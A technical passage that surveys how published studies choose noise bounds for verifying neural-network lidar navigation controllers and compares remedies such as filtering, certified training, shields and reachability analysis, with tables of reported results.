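No published study seems to compare a certified radius with measured range noise, although a limited search may have missed one. Work on the wall-following data usually reports accuracy instead. *A Comparative Study on Machine Learning Algorithms* mentions that the versions with fewer readings may be at a disadvantage if a sensor fails or is noisy, but doesn't test this. Its best neural network on all 24 readings was right on 98.1% of test scans. At nine scans a second, a 1.9% error rate would mean a wrong command about every six seconds, so sensor noise may not be that network's most urgent problem.

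Few papers even state an ε for range readings. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a robot called VIA, named after its training method. *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking* (Bellotti, Berta and colleagues) adds random noise of a chosen size. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) trains a controller that takes 541 laser readings and chooses among seven commands never to drive forward when the scan indicates an obstacle. That guarantee covers a region of inputs and has no ε. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) also uses a region without an ε for its lidar robot, but it does use an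 ε for its other task, a grid game called Jumping World.

| Study | Value | Units and input scaling | In metres | Source of the choice | Matching sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 20 lidar bins | 0.01 | Not stated | 1 cm if inputs are in metres; 3.5 cm if divided by 3.5 m | Noise setting from training | LDS-01: 1.5 cm at 0.4 m, 5 cm at 1 m |
| Bellotti and colleagues, 61 lidar rays | Up to more than 1 (random noise, not a certified box) | Standard deviation, inputs scaled to −1 to 1 | 0.6 is 30% of the lidar's range, which is not stated | Series of test levels | None given; 3 cm on a 10 m lidar would be 0.006 |
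| Lechner and colleagues, 541 laser readings | None | Region property | Not applicable | Rule about obstacles ahead | None given |
| Corsi and colleagues, 15 lidar readings | None | Region properties, inputs scaled to 0 to 1 | Not applicable | Safety rules from earlier studies | None given |
| Ivanov and colleagues, 21 to 61 lidar rays | None on the readings | Lidar model without error | 0 | Geometry of the hallway | Vanishing rays |
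| Corsi and colleagues, Jumping World | 0.5 | Grid cells, position inputs | Not applicable | Set to the noise | 0.5 cells |

Lechner and colleagues also report values of ε from 1 to 8, but these apply to camera images, so an engineer can't transfer them to the laser controller.

Jumping World is the only task in the table whose ε matches the noise. An agent picks one of four moves on a grid, and the program adds an error of up to half a cell to each coordinate of its position. Corsi and colleagues gave the verifier a box of exactly that size. The noise is artificial and has a hard limit, so no observation leaves the box. A range sensor's noise has no such limit, so the engineer has to choose a cutoff.

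### VIA and its epsilon of 0.01

He et al. trained VIA on a simulated TurtleBot3 in a 10 m square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The network receives 20 lidar bins covering 180°, the goal's distance and angle, the previous commands, and a running cost budget. (The study reports 25 inputs without the budget, but those it lists seem to total 24.) The network outputs continuous forward and turning speeds, so there is no radius within which the command stays the same.

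Training penalises the robot for coming within 50 cm of an obstacle and limits the average penalty over the worst 10% of episodes, rather than over all episodes. The verifier, POLAR, then bounds the commands the network could give if every input were off by up to ε. It represents each number inside the network as a polynomial in the input errors plus an interval for whatever the polynomial leaves out. Keeping the errors as variables lets opposite effects cancel, as in linear relaxation. So that POLAR could handle the network, He and colleagues used hidden layers of only 26 units.

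The bounds on the two speeds are proved. The program then tests safety by taking the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed and simulating the nine combinations over one control interval. It counts the state as safe if the robot stays more than 40 cm from every obstacle in all nine. He and colleagues say explicitly that this test is not a formal proof of safety.

VIA was compared with six other training methods on the same type of network. TD3 and TD7 have no safety constraint, SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit the average cost, and WCSAC and CVaR-CPO, like VIA, limit the cost of the worst episodes.

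| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Average cost | Safe states, all runs | Safe states, runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 76.7% | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% | 85.2% |
| TD7 | 78.0% | 12.0% | Not reported | 95.1% | 84.7% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| RCPO | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| WCSAC | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% | 88.1% |
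| CVaR-CPO | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% | 87.2% |
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% | 94.4% |

He and colleagues emphasise that RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA but a smaller share of safe states, so cost alone can give the wrong ranking. The share of safe states can also give the wrong ranking, since TD3 collided almost four times as often as RCPO and still had more safe states. A run has about 90 states, judging by the reported verification times, and most are far from a collision even in a run that ends in one.

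He and colleagues chose the value 0.01 to match the scale of the noise in TD3's target smoothing, a training technique that adds small random errors to commands when it estimates future reward. The size of an error in a speed command doesn't indicate the size of the error in a lidar's distance reading. The study also doesn't state the units or scaling of the lidar inputs. If they are in metres, ε is 1 cm, which is less than the LDS-01's error at any distance. If the program divides them by 3.5 m, ε is 3.5 cm, which is at least as large as that sensor's error at distances up to 70 cm.

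POLAR also applies ε to the previous commands, which the robot knows exactly. This makes the bounds wider than sensor noise alone would require.

In 500 trials on a real Clearpath Jackal robot, the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while the share of safe states barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. He et al. attribute the lower success rate to problems of physical deployment, including sensor noise and motor delays, and take the steady share of safe states as a sign that the safety margins carried over. It is at least as plausible that the check doesn't capture what caused the extra collisions. On the Jackal, the bounds on the two speeds were on average only 0.020 m/s and 0.099 rad/s wide. Over a tenth of a second, differences of that size change the robot's position by 2 mm and its heading by about half a degree. At this ε, whether a state counts as safe probably depends much more on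 how close the robot already is to an obstacle than on the controller's sensitivity to noise.

Measuring the noise in the Jackal's lidar readings of a still scene, and giving POLAR a separate noise limit for each reading, would show whether sensor noise can explain the collisions.

### Injected noise in the CARLA parking study

Bellotti and colleagues studied a car that parks itself in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its network takes readings from 61 lidar rays and some signals from the vehicle, and outputs throttle, brake, steering and reverse. The network receives the last five frames together, covering one second, so any of 305 lidar values could be wrong. In earlier tests the car parked successfully in 96% of attempts.

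They took one moment from each of three successful parking manoeuvres and defined two dangerous outputs for each moment, such as strong acceleration to the left with a parked car on either side. They then used Marabou, the verifier from the TurtleBot3 study, to check whether the network produced those outputs. Without noise, Marabou returned UNSAT in all six cases, meaning that the network produced none of the dangerous outputs.

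They next added Gaussian noise to the lidar signal and repeated each query 1,000 times. A second series used pixel noise, which replaces some readings with other values in the range and so resembles dropouts or the effect of rain. At low and medium levels, both kinds of noise usually increased the share of dangerous outputs, which reached 11% for strong acceleration to the left under Gaussian noise. Beyond a noise level of about 0.6, the share fell again because the car increasingly stood still. Under pixel noise, the car stopped less often, in no more than 60% of cases.

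These results don't certify a radius. Bellotti and colleagues leave local robustness and queries over ranges of inputs to future work, so each query seems to fix the input at one noisy scan. Running the network once on that scan would give the same answer as Marabou. Repeating this 1,000 times measures a failure rate under the chosen noise, with the usual limits of random testing. To certify the network at the same three moments, an engineer would give Marabou an interval for each reading and run one query per moment.

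The noise levels are also much larger than a lidar's. If the scale from −1 to 1 spans a range of 10 m, a standard deviation of 0.6 is 3 m, while a 3 cm error is 0.006. Additive noise can push an input beyond the training range, and often does once the standard deviation exceeds 1. A real sensor would clip such a reading to its limits, so a car with a real lidar may not tend to stop under extreme noise.

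### How the comparison can mislead

A single ε often hides differences in scale between inputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) bounds the error in an obstacle's observed position and notes that a single ε makes sense for images because all pixels have the same scale. A steering network may receive metres, radians and speeds together, so a published ε is usable only if the study gives the scaling of every perturbed input.

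Even when the units are clear, an average radius may not show that some scans have a radius of zero. Reporting the share of scans with a factor t of at least 1 avoids this problem and also allows for sensors whose error depends on distance.

That share can still be misleading if the test scans come mostly from open floor. In a study by Corsi and colleagues, a lidar robot collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary test episodes, depending on the training seed. When they started it near inputs for which a verifier had found violations, the rate was 17% to 23%. Between 0.8% and 2.8% of the checked input region violated a safety rule, so ordinary driving rarely reached the dangerous part. The violations were also specific to each network. Four other networks started near the first one's violations collided in only 1% to 3% of episodes, so an engineer can't reuse one set of difficult scans for every controller.

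A small certified radius may also reflect a loose bound rather than a fragile controller. In the two-reading example, linear relaxation certified 20 cm for a scan whose true radius was 30 cm, so a sensor error of 25 cm would have seemed too large even though the controller could tolerate it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) shows the same effect for a whole control system, where a bound that follows the network closely certified a larger safe region for one cart-pole controller than a Lipschitz bound did. Only the tightness of the bounds differed. Tightness can also vary between versions of one tool. The optimised POLAR that VIA uses, introduced in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022), gives tighter bounds than the original on the same network.

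The engineer can tell the two apart by running an attack alongside the proof. Let c be the certified radius, a the size of the smallest error the attack finds that changes the command, and e the sensor's error, all measured in the same way.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e ≤ c | The certificate covers the sensor's error |
| a ≤ e | A scan within the sensor's error limits changes the command |
| c < e < a | Undecided, because neither the proof nor the attack reaches e |

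In the undecided case, changing the controller is premature. Running a complete verifier once at ε = e usually settles the question for a network of this size. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer should check whether a real sensor could produce that combination of errors before deciding what to repair.

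## What to do when the bound is too small

A verifier may find a scan within the sensor's error limits that makes the controller choose an unsafe command. If a real sensor could produce that scan, the engineer has to reduce the sensor's errors, change the controller or check its commands while the robot drives. The table lists five remedies in rough order of effort.

| Remedy | Change to the network | Main cost |
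|---|---|---|
| Filter the scan | None | Delay, or loss of detail |
| Take more scans before moving | None | Time spent standing still |
| Pick the action with the best worst-case score | None, only a new selection rule | Excessive caution |
| Retrain | New weights | Lower accuracy, and every proof has to be repeated |
| Add a shield | None, unless the engineer redesigns the controller around it | Computing time, and some lost performance |

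### Filtering the scan

A filter combines several raw readings into each value that the network receives. If the filter takes a minimum, average or median, changing every raw reading by at most ε changes the filtered value by at most ε. This is because adding ε to every reading raises the filtered value by exactly ε, and no other change of at most ε per reading can raise it further. If the network tolerates 2 cm of error on the filtered scan, the filter and network together therefore tolerate 2 cm on every raw reading, so the engineer can certify the network alone.

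Averaging four frames leaves the certified radius unchanged but halves the standard deviation of independent jitter, so a radius that equaled two standard deviations now equals four. For 24 readings at 10 Hz, this reduces the number of scans outside the certified box from about 24,200 an hour to about 55.

Averaging frames also adds delay. At 10 Hz, the four frames are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds old, so their average describes the scene as it was 0.15 seconds ago. If the robot approaches a wall at 0.6 m/s, the averaged front reading is 9 cm too long, a much larger error than a few millimetres of jitter. When the robot turns, the average mixes distances to different surfaces. Averaging therefore works best on a robot that moves slowly or stops before each decision.

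Averaging neighbouring beams adds no delay, but it can hide a thin obstacle. If one of five beams hits a post at 0.2 m and the other four read 3 m, the average is 2.44 m. The robustness certificate still holds, because it concerns only changes in the readings. But a proof that the network never drives forward at a reading below 20 cm no longer protects the robot from the post. Taking the minimum of the five beams instead of the average would preserve the 0.2 m reading.

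A single false zero makes the minimum of a set of readings zero, whereas the median of five readings stays within the range of the correct ones as long as no more than two are wrong. Suppose each reading drops out independently with a probability of 0.1%. A median over three frames then fails only if at least two of the three readings drop out. This reduces the number of 24-reading scans with a false value from about 850 an hour to two or three, but adds a delay of about one frame. A pane of glass, however, can corrupt the same beam in every frame, and the median does not remove that error.

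A median over neighbouring beams would remove the post as well as the dropouts. It is safer to take the median of each beam over time first, and then the minimum over each group of beams.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes the lidar filter used on a real robot, the Hello Robot Stretch 2. The lidar returns 1,080 readings per turn, but the controller takes only 11 rays, 18° apart. For each ray, the program averages the valid readings from about five neighbouring beams, then averages the result over three to five frames. If a ray has no valid reading, the program sets it to the maximum of 3 m.

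Setting a missing reading to 3 m is risky because the network treats 3 m as free space. The lidar has a range of up to 12 m, so in most rooms a missing reading is more likely to come from a dark or shiny surface than from open floor. Setting it to zero would be safer, but a single faulty beam could then keep the robot from moving forward.

### Taking more scans before moving

A robot that can stand still can average as many scans as it needs. If the jitter has standard deviation σ, keeping the average within a radius r at a width of k standard deviations takes

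n ≥ (kσ / r)²

scans. With the Hokuyo UTM-30LX's scatter of 5.7 mm and k = 4.9, a radius of 1 cm takes 8 scans, or 0.8 seconds at 10 Hz. A radius of 1 mm takes about 780 scans, or 78 seconds. Exactly on a decision boundary no number is enough, so the robot needs a time limit and a safe action to fall back on.

The formula assumes that the engineer fixes n in advance. If the robot instead stops as soon as the evidence looks good enough, each extra scan adds another chance that noise alone will push the evidence past the threshold. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) uses a test that remains valid however often the robot checks. The test certifies that cells of a map are free, not that a neural network's action is correct, and Korchi and Waga tried it only in simulation.

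In their simulator, each visible cell returns a number Z that averages −1 if the cell is free and +1 if it is occupied, with Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ. After each scan, the robot adds 2Z/σ² to the cell's evidence E. It certifies the cell as free once

E ≤ −ln(N / δ)

where N is the number of cells in the map and δ is the collision probability allowed for the whole mission, set at 5%. On a map of 512 × 512 cells the threshold is about −15.5. A free cell adds −2/σ² per scan on average, so certification takes about 3 scans at σ = 0.6 and 11 at σ = 1.2.

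For an occupied cell, exp(−E) has an expected value of 1 after any number of scans. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches N/δ is at most δ/N. Over all cells, these chances add up to at most δ. The robot moves only when it has certified every cell its body would newly cover, so a collision requires at least one false certificate.

The robot completed all 324 test missions without a collision and took an average of 123 scans per mission. A robot that always took four scans at each position also completed every mission, but averaged 224 scans. When both used the same route-planning settings, the first robot took 71% fewer scans at the lowest noise level and 14% fewer at the highest.

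In another test, each cell's error partly carried over from one scan to the next. The robot completed none of 54 missions, almost always because it could not certify the next cell. The robot that took four scans completed 30 missions but collided in seven. Extra scans therefore help against jitter, but not against glass or a drifting bias.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A controller normally compares its actions' scores at the reported scan. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare the lowest score that each action could have anywhere in the box around that scan:

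chosen action = the a with the highest value of min z_a(x′), taken over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced an earlier version of CARRL. CARRL uses linear relaxation to find a lower bound on each score and works with an already trained network.

In the two-reading example, FORWARD scores 0.7 at f = 0.85 and l = 0.5, and TURN always scores 0.6, so the ordinary rule picks FORWARD. But with ε = 10 cm, FORWARD's score could be as low as 0.5, so CARRL picks TURN. With the left reading at 0.5 m, CARRL drives forward only when the front reading is above 0.90 m, compared with 0.80 m for the ordinary rule.

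The new rule also has a decision boundary, so an error of one millimetre at 0.90 m can still change the command. But whenever CARRL picks FORWARD here, FORWARD's score is higher than TURN's throughout the box. The certified radius of the new rule would not reflect this improvement, because it depends only on whether the command changes, not on how bad the new command could be.

CARRL is guaranteed to avoid an action that might be bad when another is reliably better, provided it computes each action's minimum score exactly. If one action scores at most q somewhere in the box and another scores more than q everywhere in it, CARRL never picks the first. With approximate bounds it might, if the bound on the second action's score is too loose.

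CARRL also limits the expected reward the robot can lose by not knowing the true scan. The limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. In the example, FORWARD could score up to 0.9 and the chosen action, TURN, scores at least 0.6, so the loss is at most 0.3.

Both guarantees assume the scores are accurate estimates of future reward, so CARRL suits networks trained with DDQN. Everett and colleagues also propose using it on networks whose scores represent probabilities, such as those trained with PPO, but this is harder to justify. Adding the same amount to every score at one scan leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change which action has the best worst-case score.

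CARRL was tested on a simulated vehicle that picks one of 11 heading changes, from 30° left to 30° right, while another agent crosses its path. The inputs are positions, velocities and sizes, not range readings, and the errors affected only the other agent's measured position. Raising ε reduced collisions under both random noise and a gradient-based attack. The average reward rose until ε reached about 0.1, but dropped significantly above about 0.2 as the vehicle became too cautious. At ε = 2.0, the vehicle moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

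On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, an attack of size 0.075 reduced the average reward from 200 to 105. CARRL with ε = 0.1 brought it back to 200.

The extra computing time is small. In the collision task, a decision took 1.85 milliseconds instead of 0.30. Tighter bounds from linear programming gave the same action as the faster bounds in more than 99% of steps for ε below 0.1, so the faster bounds were good enough there.

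For a sensor with Gaussian noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations to get 95% confidence. This is correct for a single reading, but in a scan of 24 readings, all of them fall within that bound only a third of the time. Raising that to 95% takes an ε of about 3.1 standard deviations, which also makes the robot more cautious.

### Retraining on difficult scans

Adversarial training looks for the most harmful error in each training example and teaches the network to give the right command despite it. It minimises the average of

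max loss(x + e, y), taken over all errors e with |eᵢ| ≤ ε

where y is the correct command and the loss measures how far the network is from choosing it. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so the training program usually approximates it with one gradient step:

e = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Several smaller steps find stronger attacks but take longer. A network trained on these attacks often has a larger true radius, but training doesn't prove this, so the engineer still has to run a verifier.

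A variant called TRADES replaces the correct command y with the network's own output on the unaltered input. This could suit the TurtleBot3 controller, which has no list of correct commands, but it would also make the network's existing mistakes more stable when the input changes.

In either version, ε should be less than half the distance between training scans that need different commands. Otherwise their boxes overlap, and the network is trained to output both commands for the scans in the overlap.

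Adversarial training can severely reduce accuracy. Lechner and colleagues trained networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. After adversarial training against large errors, none of the networks could drive safely, whereas most of those with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in familiar conditions without a crash. In their gesture-recognition test, the largest network, with 304 million parameters, scored 88.9% on new images after an advanced form of adversarial training, compared with 85.9% after ordinary training. A steering controller that has to stay small enough for a complete verifier may not benefit similarly.

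The engineer can also retrain on counterexamples. When a verifier finds a scan that leads to a forbidden action, the engineer adds the scan to the training data with a safe action, retrains the network, and runs the verifier again. With reinforcement learning, the simulator can start episodes in a scene that produces the scan, if one exists.

This cycle of corrections is not guaranteed to end, because correcting one part of the input space can create a violation elsewhere, as further training sometimes did in the TurtleBot3 study.

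### Training for a proof

Certified training puts the bound into the training objective. The program uses interval propagation to compute a lower bound on the correct action's score and an upper bound on every other action's score, then calculates the loss from these bounds. This loss is never lower than the true worst loss in the box, which an attack may underestimate. If the correct action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, the proof for that example is complete.

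This training also favours weights for which intervals are accurate. At f = 1.0 and l = 0.5, intervals certify only 10 cm for the two-reading network, although its true radius is 20 cm. A different network with

FORWARD = 2 × ReLU(f − 0.5)

gives the same scores around that scan, but intervals certify the full 20 cm. The restriction to such weights can also make the network less accurate.

Lechner and colleagues applied a related method, safety-domain training, to their controller, which uses 541 laser readings to choose among seven commands: stay, three ways of driving forward and three ways of reversing. The program propagates whole regions of scans that indicate an obstacle ahead, rather than a box around each example, and penalises any forward command there. The three safety levels differ in what counts as an obstacle, from several consecutive short readings to a single one. The table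 shows accuracy on 570 validation scans for two sizes of network.

| Safety level | 1.4 million parameters | 5.7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| 1 | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| 3 (strictest) | 52.8% | 53.9% |

Earlier experiments on the physical robot suggested that acceptable driving requires more than 80%. None of the networks with a safety guarantee reached that level, and larger networks improved the results by only a few percentage points. Safety-domain training also ran for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 20 for ordinary training.

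At the strictest level, the networks may have almost stopped choosing forward commands. The seven commands are equally common in the data, so a network that never chose a forward command could be right at most 57% of the time, slightly above the 53% to 54% accuracy in the table.

These figures date from 2022 and come from one dataset with 2,705 training scans. They are a baseline for newer certified training methods, which could do better.

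### Adding a shield

A shield checks each command before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would break a safety rule. For a controller with a short list of actions, the simplest shield removes the forbidden actions and picks the highest-scoring one that remains. If the only rule is "never drive forward when the front reading is below 22 cm", the shield needs a single comparison and guarantees that the robot obeys the rule at every reading.

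The shield uses the same sensor as the network, so its thresholds need the same allowance for sensor error as the regions described earlier. If the lidar doesn't detect a glass door, the shield won't either. The shield's rules must also allow at least one action in every situation, so the robot usually needs a stop command.

More complicated rules can take much longer to check than the network takes to run. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this cost by switching the shield off wherever they have already shown the controller to be safe:

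1. The program ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes that appear safe and boxes that may not be.
2. Marabou checks the apparently safe boxes exactly and reclassifies any that contain a violation.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones, because there can be about 60,000 of them.
4. An optional step rewrites these boxes as a shorter logical formula.
5. While the robot drives, the shield runs only when the current input lies in an unsafe box.

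Merging boxes may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

The tests covered two tasks, with five controllers for each. In Particle World, an agent with four distance sensors picks one of four directions, and its network also sets the length of the step. In Mapless Navigation, a robot with seven lidar readings outputs continuous speeds. The table shows computing time as a multiple of the time without a shield.

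| Task | Shield always on | Shield on only in unsafe boxes | Share of steps with the shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29% to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1% to 62% |

None of the Particle World controllers had collided in 100 random trials, but Marabou found violations in all five controllers. Dividing the space took 4 to 8 minutes per controller, and the exact check took 1.4 to 2.3 hours. The researchers skipped the exact check for Mapless Navigation, so the guarantee for the lidar robot is only probabilistic.

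The computational savings are large because the shield evaluates 1,000 logical formulas. If the rules consist of a few distance thresholds, checking them directly may be faster than testing whether the scan lies in a certified box. The offline analysis is still useful because it shows where the shield might have to intervene.

### FEARL and its 11-ray safety module

Some robots use language and vision models that are far too large to verify. FEARL, the system for which Corsi, Kim and Fox built the filter described above, divides the work between two networks. The large network processes the camera image and instructions and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network combines these numbers with the range readings to choose the action. The safety rules must hold for every possible list, so an error in the large network's output cannot invalidate the certificate.

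For indoor navigation, the small network receives 11 lidar rays across the front half-circle, each capped at 3 m, plus 12 or 16 numbers from the large network. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and chooses between turning left, turning right and driving forward. Corsi and colleagues used ε-ProVe with 3,500 samples per box and no exact check afterwards, aiming for violations in at most 0.5% of the certified volume at 99.99% confidence.

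| | Simulation, custom model | Simulation, SmolVLA model | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified share of the input volume | 78.9% | 91.2% | 77.1% |
| Success without the shield | 73.1% | 80.1% | 61.1% |
| Success with the shield | 71.3% | 68.2% | 61.1% |
| Collisions without the shield | 1.3% | 2.7% | 27.8% |
| Collisions with the shield | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps in which the shield intervened | 0.12% | 1.13% | 7.8% |

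The version with SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model, had the larger certified volume, but the shield lowered its success rate by 12 percentage points despite replacing only about one command in 90. So a larger certified volume doesn't guarantee less disruption, because the robot may spend much of its time in the uncertified part. Corsi and colleagues prove that the fraction of time the shield is active can't exceed the uncertified volume multiplied by the highest density of the robot's inputs. If the robot visits some inputs five times as often as it would under a uniform distribution, the limit for an uncertified volume of 22.9% is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out a shield that is always active.

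The five safety rules forbid turning left or driving forward when rays on the left read 20 cm or less, turning right or driving forward when rays on the right do, and driving forward when the middle rays do. The notation does not specify whether one short ray in a group triggers a rule or all of them must be short. If one is enough, short readings on both sides forbid all three commands. Such scans make up 8.5% of the volume, so no network could satisfy the rules on more than 91.5% of it, and SmolVLA's 91.2% is close to the maximum. If all the rays in a group must be short, the rules apply to less than 1% of the volume, and an allowance of 0.5% could permit violations in a large part of the region where the rules apply.

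The certificate for the real robot is weaker, because it uses only 100 samples per box. Corsi and colleagues state the same 0.5% allowance at 97.6% confidence. But 100 samples without a violation support an allowance of only about 3.7% per box at that confidence, by the formula given earlier for ε-ProVe. The 0.5% figure would need a different argument, such as averaging over many boxes.

The real robot drove in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 m, using the network trained in simulation. In one episode the tracking system reported the wrong position, but the robot still avoided obstacles, because the shield uses only the lidar.

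With the shield on, the robot had no collisions in 18 episodes. The 27.8% collision rate without it matches 5 collisions in 18 episodes. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would have occurred in the unshielded group only about 2% of the time, so the shield probably helped. But the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% at the same confidence would take 299 episodes without a collision.

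## From one decision to a whole drive

Suppose a controller picks an acceptable action at 99.9% of its steps. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing 500 steps without one is

0.999^500 = 61%

At ten decisions a second, 500 steps take 50 seconds. Raising the chance of completing them without a failure to 99% requires a failure rate of about one in 50,000 steps. Failures in consecutive scans are rarely independent, but however they are related, a failure rate of 0.1% per step means the chance of at least one failure in 500 steps can't exceed 500 × 0.1% = 50%. If failures cluster, for example in front of a pane of glass, more drives have none, but the others have many.

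The 61% is not the chance of avoiding a crash. If a failure means any change of action, most failures may be harmless. For example, a TurtleBot3 that wrongly moves 5 cm forward with a metre of free floor ahead can still turn at the next step. A drive can also end in a crash even if every action has a certificate. A car that enters a corner too close to the wall may receive the same command for every scan within the noise and still hit the wall because it can't turn sharply enough.

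The robot's motion also adds errors that a certificate for a scan does not cover. Suppose the wheels slip during a 30° turn and the robot turns only 28°. A beam that should have hit a wall 50 cm away at 60° from the perpendicular may now hit it at 62°, which changes the correct reading from 1.00 m to about 1.07 m. The unexpected pose alone has then changed the reading by more than the 5 cm error limit of the TurtleBot3's original lidar at this distance.

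### The closed loop

A proof about a whole drive has to follow the robot's pose, meaning its position and heading. Write q_t for the pose at step t. Each step then consists of

scan: x_t = g(q_t) + e_t
action: a_t = F(x_t)
motion: q_{t+1} = f(q_t, a_t) + w_t

The function g uses a map to predict the error-free scan at each pose, e_t is the sensor's error, F is the controller, f describes how each action moves the robot, and w_t covers wheel slip. The engineer has to supply g, f, and limits on e_t and w_t.

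Reachability analysis applies these equations to a whole set of poses at once. It starts with every pose in which the robot might begin, then finds the scans those poses can produce and the actions the controller can choose for those scans. It applies those actions to the poses to get the next set, and repeats. If none of the resulting sets touches an obstacle, no drive that fits the model collides within the number of steps analysed.

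With the left wall at 50 cm, the two-reading network from the section on certified bounds picks FORWARD when the front reading is above 80 cm and TURN when it is below. Suppose the robot starts 90 cm to 1 m from the wall ahead and moves 5 cm with each FORWARD command. With a perfect sensor, it makes its first turn when the wall ahead is between 75 and 80 cm away.

If the front reading can be off by up to 3 cm, the controller may still pick FORWARD at any distance above 77 cm, so the first turn happens between 72 and 83 cm. At 80 cm the true radius is zero, and no method can certify the action there. The robot still stays at least 72 cm from the wall until it turns, and either action is safe at that distance.

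### Branches and merging

When a set of poses can lead to more than one action, the analysis splits the set by action and follows each part separately. If sensor error could produce several actions at the same pose, that pose is included in several parts. With three actions, there can be up to 3^T branches after T steps, which is 59,049 after 10 steps and about 3.5 billion after 20.

Certificates for single decisions reduce this number. If a certificate covers the sensor's error for every scan that a set of poses can produce, the set does not split. If every possible run of 500 steps contains at most 25 decisions without a certificate, each with two possible actions, there are at most 2^25 (about 34 million) branches instead of 2^500.

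Merging branches reduces the number further, and loses no precision if the branches lead to the same poses. For example, a TurtleBot3 that makes exact turns ends in the same pose after LEFT then RIGHT as after RIGHT then LEFT. In other cases, the merged set can include poses that the robot never reaches. Suppose a box extends 20 cm to either side of a robot's original path. One branch passes the box 30 to 50 cm to the left of that path, and the other passes it 30 to 50 cm to the right. The smallest interval that contains both branches also contains the box, so the analysis reports a possible collision although both branches are safe.

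### Bounds on the probability of failure

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, a method for controllers that choose from a list of actions. It uses bounds on the network's scores to split each set of states until the controller picks the same action throughout each part, then calculates where that action leads.

The program builds these sets into a Markov decision process, a model in which each state has one or more choices and each choice leads to other states with known probabilities. In MOSAIC, the choices represent the parts into which a set was split, and the program assumes the one most likely to lead to failure. The probabilities represent faults in carrying out an action. The result is an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. If the bound is too high for some starting states, the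 program divides them more finely and repeats the calculation.

The experiments used a pendulum and CartPole, the pole-balancing task. Each action had a 20% chance of running twice. The networks had three hidden layers of 64 units and received positions, angles and speeds instead of range readings. MOSAIC analysed seven steps. The pendulum's model grew to about 225,000 states after refinement and took roughly 50 minutes to analyse. CartPole's model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. For comparison, a TurtleBot3 can move at most 35 cm in seven steps.

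*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to controllers that choose actions at random according to softmax probabilities. These probabilities vary within a set of states, so the new model gives each action a range of probabilities. A mixed-integer program bounds each action's score. Combining an action's highest score with the lowest scores of the others gives its highest possible probability.

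The formula printed in the study instead uses one minus the other actions' lowest scores, which is probably a misprint. With two actions, if the first scores at most 0 and the second at least −2, the first action's probability can be as high as 88%, but the printed formula gives a maximum of 5%. A reimplementation should use the lowest scores themselves.

The study also measured the effect of merging sets of states. The program merged a new set into an earlier one only if the earlier set fully contained it. The table shows selected results for networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units.

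| Task and number of steps | Shape of the sets | Merging | Bound on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 | Rectangles | Yes | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, 20 | Rectangles | No | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball, 20 | Octagons | Yes | 0% | 33 min |
| Cruise control, 7 | Octagons | Yes | 7.8% | 60 min |
| Cruise control, 7 | Octagons | No | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum, 6 | Rectangles | Yes | 5.7% | 71 min |
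| Inverted pendulum, 6 | Rectangles | No | 5.7% | 69 min |

The analysis with octagons proves that the ball controller cannot fail within 20 steps, so the 63% comes entirely from the approximation. Large rectangles absorbed most of the other states and eventually overlapped with the unsafe ones. Octagons fit the sets more closely because they can have diagonal sides. They removed the problem but added three minutes of computation. On the pendulum, the sets were small enough that merging them did not change the bound. The step counts are typically the largest the program could handle within three hours.

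### Predicting the scan from a known map

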